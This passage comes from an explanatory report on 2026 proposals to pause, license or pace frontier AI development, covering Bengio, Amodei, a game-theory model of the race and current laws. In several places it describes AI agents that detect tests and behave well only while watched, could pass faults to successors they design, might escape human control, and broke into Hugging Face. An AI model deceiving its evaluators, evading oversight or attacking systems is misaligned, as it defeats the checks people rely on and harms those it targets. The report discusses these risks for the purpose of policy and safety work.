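Planning is much harder to inspect. In a textbook reinforcement learning program, the discount rate is a number in the code, but a finished language model has no such number that an auditor could read to see how much weight it gives to long-term results. Regulators could limit each run to an hour, but an agent that leaves notes for its next run can pursue a project for months in one-hour sessions. Regulators would also have to limit its memory, which would make it less useful for the long jobs customers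 want done.

### AI that designs its successors

Bengio's most urgent request to the companies is not to use an untrusted AI to design the next generation. He told Wiblin that this was "the most crazy, dangerous bet" they were on track to make. Models often detect when they are being tested, so one that seems honest may not be. If such a model helped build its successor, it could pass on its faults, and people might understand the new system even less.

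The request does not specify how much help from AI is too much. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, describes three stages in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). People first run the research with AI's help, then AI does most of it under their supervision, and finally AI builds its successor alone. He puts the companies in the middle stage. Bengio would set a very high bar for letting an AI design the next version, but he has not said which test the AI would have to pass. Outsiders would need access to a company's internal records to see which models had worked on what. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, partly so that officials can follow this kind of research.

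### Agents that nobody can test safely

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They think nobody can test such an agent properly. A test is dangerous if it gives the agent a real chance to escape human control. If it doesn't, an agent clever enough to notice will behave well, and the testers will learn nothing from that.

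This argument is convincing for tests that an agent passes, but a failed test is still informative, and the agents of July 2026 failed theirs badly. Testing can therefore justify stopping an agent long before it can justify trusting one. Researchers may also find evidence that doesn't depend on an agent's behaviour, for instance by reading its internal activity, but they can't yet do this reliably enough to certify an agent.

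To enforce the ban, the five authors want regulators to control the resources developers need to build such agents, including powerful pretrained models, and to require reports from whoever has them. Inspectors could then look for these resources before an agent exists. It is hard to decide where "sufficiently capable" begins. A threshold set too low would ban useful agents that pose no such danger, but with one set too high, the first agent to cross it might already be beyond control.

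### A ban on superintelligence, and a treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed it. Unlike the pause requested in 2023, the ban has no time limit. Experts disagree even about whether a loss of control is plausible, so a consensus could take decades and the ban might be close to permanent.

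No one can tell before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence, so regulators would have to limit something they can measure, usually computing power. Large data centres use as much electricity as towns, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so both are easier to find than a program. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, regulators would have to lower their limit tenfold about every three years and four months, and it would eventually cover ordinary data centres.

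Bengio made a broader demand at the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he wants developers to prove to outside experts that a system would be safe to train and safe to release. Developers would need licences, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and would have to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance. He also spoke of "international agreements", and a week earlier he had told AFP that AI must be governed through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards" (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026).

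This requirement would be harder to meet for AI than for medicine, because researchers can count a drug's side effects in thousands of patients but can't run a trial to count catastrophes. Regulators would have to accept a theoretical argument, such as the one Bengio is developing for his predictor, or refuse a licence. Insurance could make companies pay for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and insurers would charge careless companies more, but no insurer could pay out after a disaster that destroyed it too.

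Under the simplest treaty Bengio has said he would accept, countries would promise to develop advanced AI only in a safe way, never to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and to share its benefits. He would start with a group of countries, ideally democracies, but that leaves open what countries outside it would do.

### Would China go ahead anyway?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He would stop if he came to think they couldn't. He thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so if they alone stopped for a year, they could lose the whole lead.

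Bengio told the Security Council that the race is "not a law of nature" and threatens every nation. How well this answers Amodei depends on the danger. An AI that escaped its developers would endanger China wherever it was built, so the Chinese government has its own reason to prevent that. But a country could gain by secretly building obedient agents that are very good at hacking or running weapons while its rival kept to an agreement against them. A treaty against uncontrollable systems therefore looks more achievable than one against powerful agents in general, although the same training run could produce either an uncontrollable system or an obedient one.

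Checking compliance would also be harder than with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes specialised plants and materials, whereas a forbidden training run may look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre. IFP calls for better verification technology for this reason. The two governments have some contact, and Amodei welcomes in his essay White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far short of a treaty but could help to build one.

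### Slowing down while keeping agents

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, asks for less than any of these bans. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within a day. He also quotes an early count, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, which found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's had signed.

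Soares called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he argued, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz answered that vaguer wording won more signatures from influential people. He is probably right, but the wording also lets people sign without accepting any particular slowdown.

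Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November he proposed legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) summarises the terms:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
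- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers including loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank examiners do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one.
- An agency would stop models that reach a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

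Amodei and Bengio disagree about a pause, but Amodei's plan includes a power to block training, which brings their positions closer. Parekh calls this power close to a licence to train. The main difference is that Bengio would forbid a dangerous system until its developer proved it safe, while Amodei expects most training to continue under supervision. Amodei's plan also doesn't directly limit how much an agent may do without approval, so it does little to address Mitchell's concern.

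The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Suppose researchers would need 90 days to develop the next model using their old one, and a new model lets them work faster. During the wait, they keep using the old one.

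| How much the new model speeds up the work | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 72 days | 75 days | 84 days | 90 days |
| 2 times | 45 days | 52 days | 75 days | 90 days |
| 10 times | 9 days | 22 days | 63 days | 90 days |

When the new model speeds up the work only a little, a 14-day wait delays the next model by three days. If it made the work ten times as fast, the same wait would more than double the time to the next model. The rule would therefore slow companies only slightly now and most if AI started improving itself rapidly, which is when people would most need the time. Companies could weaken the rule by making many small upgrades, each too small to trigger a wait. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research, but a faster way to train a safe model may speed up the training of any model.

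A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Companies would raise these limits as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that the proposal includes no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

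### What delay would cost

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view any delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. If powerful AI would save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 10 million such deaths, or 0.125% of eight billion people. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points. Anyone who puts that risk at 10%, as many researchers do, would only need to believe that the extra year removed about one-eightieth of it.

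The calculation favours delay only if the extra time makes people safer. If companies spent the year hoarding chips, or a more reckless developer caught up, the risk might not fall. Bengio also argues that the benefits don't require untrusted agents, because a predictor could help scientists find cures while people did the experiments. That would be slower, but how much slower would depend on how much of medical research agents could speed up, and clinical trials take years whoever designs the drug.

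### Why companies don't slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard puzzle from game theory to explain the companies' position. In one version, two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100 points. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer has an 80% chance of winning. Each company that races also adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe, in which neither gets anything.

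| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A expects 50, B expects 50 | A expects 18, B expects 72 |
| **A races** | A expects 72, B expects 18 | A expects 40, B expects 40 |

A gains 22 points by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and expect 40 points each, though they would have had 50 each if both had gone slowly. A fine of more than 22 points for racing would make going slowly the better choice. This is the best argument for a law, because a law would protect a company that wants to be careful from one that doesn't.

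The example also shows how badly companies can judge the danger. It assumes that a catastrophe is no worse for a company than losing the race, although a catastrophe would also harm everyone else. Under this assumption, A would keep racing against a slow rival until its own racing added a 37.5% chance of catastrophe. Bengio is right that racing is a choice, but the companies are also right that the first to stop would be at a disadvantage.

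AI companies could agree with each other to slow down. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to do so in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). However, competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, named antitrust as one obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. A pace set by government would avoid this problem.

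### The pauses so far

Companies have nevertheless stopped some work on their own. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

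Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of the lead he thinks American companies have over China. The day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind attributed the jump in its Gemini model's abilities to self-improvement.

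These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and survive. But they were short, and each company decided for itself when to start again. They concerned training, security and releases, and did not reduce the autonomy of agents already on sale. In August, the month of OpenAI's first announced pause, Anthropic made Claude Code's automated check the default, so its users approve fewer actions themselves.

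### Open models and the charge of regulatory capture

Rules that apply only to the leading companies would not cover models whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model, and its users can remove its safeguards or connect it to any tool. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter presenting openness as a path to safety, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic did not sign, but Willison notes that the company says it has never advocated a ban on open models. Openness lets outsiders study a system, and Hugging Face's staff needed an open model to analyse the attack on them.

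Rules for data centres could close part of the gap. Running a few copies of a large model takes little equipment, but running tens of thousands of agents at once takes a great deal. In his speech, Bengio proposes duties for companies that host frontier systems as well as for those that develop them. Such duties could hinder a large swarm of agents, but they would do little to stop one person with a stolen password and a capable agent.

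Other opponents think the large companies want rules because rules would protect them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company with thousands of employees can afford audits that would ruin a start-up, and a limit on capability could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

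Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June, would have exempted most small companies. Quartz (2026) reports that it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Those terms weaken Sacks's objection but do not remove it, because a challenger would still face the rules just as it became a serious rival. Who writes the thresholds and whether they also bind Anthropic matter more than Amodei's motives.

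Dave Karpf also distrusts the companies, but he wants more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Bengio also fears concentrated power, so he wants several countries to control advanced AI together, but his licensing plan could reduce the number of companies able to build it.

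### What the law requires in December 2026

The heads of the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Two days later, Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes". Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, are preparing a broad AI bill, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

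The main laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to document and disclose how they handle risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign rules, finds the same measures in many laws, including written safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. These laws don't limit how much a company's agents may do without human involvement.

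Even the reporting rules have gaps. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so an attack in which agents break into a company without hurting anyone may not qualify under that category. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, with exceptions for some tests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office.

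The EU's AI Act comes closer to limiting autonomy. It requires designers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make sure people can oversee and stop the systems. For some uses of face recognition, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

A few older and narrower laws already reserve certain decisions for people, without having to define an agent. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with some exceptions. California requires health insurers to have a qualified clinician, rather than software alone, make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.
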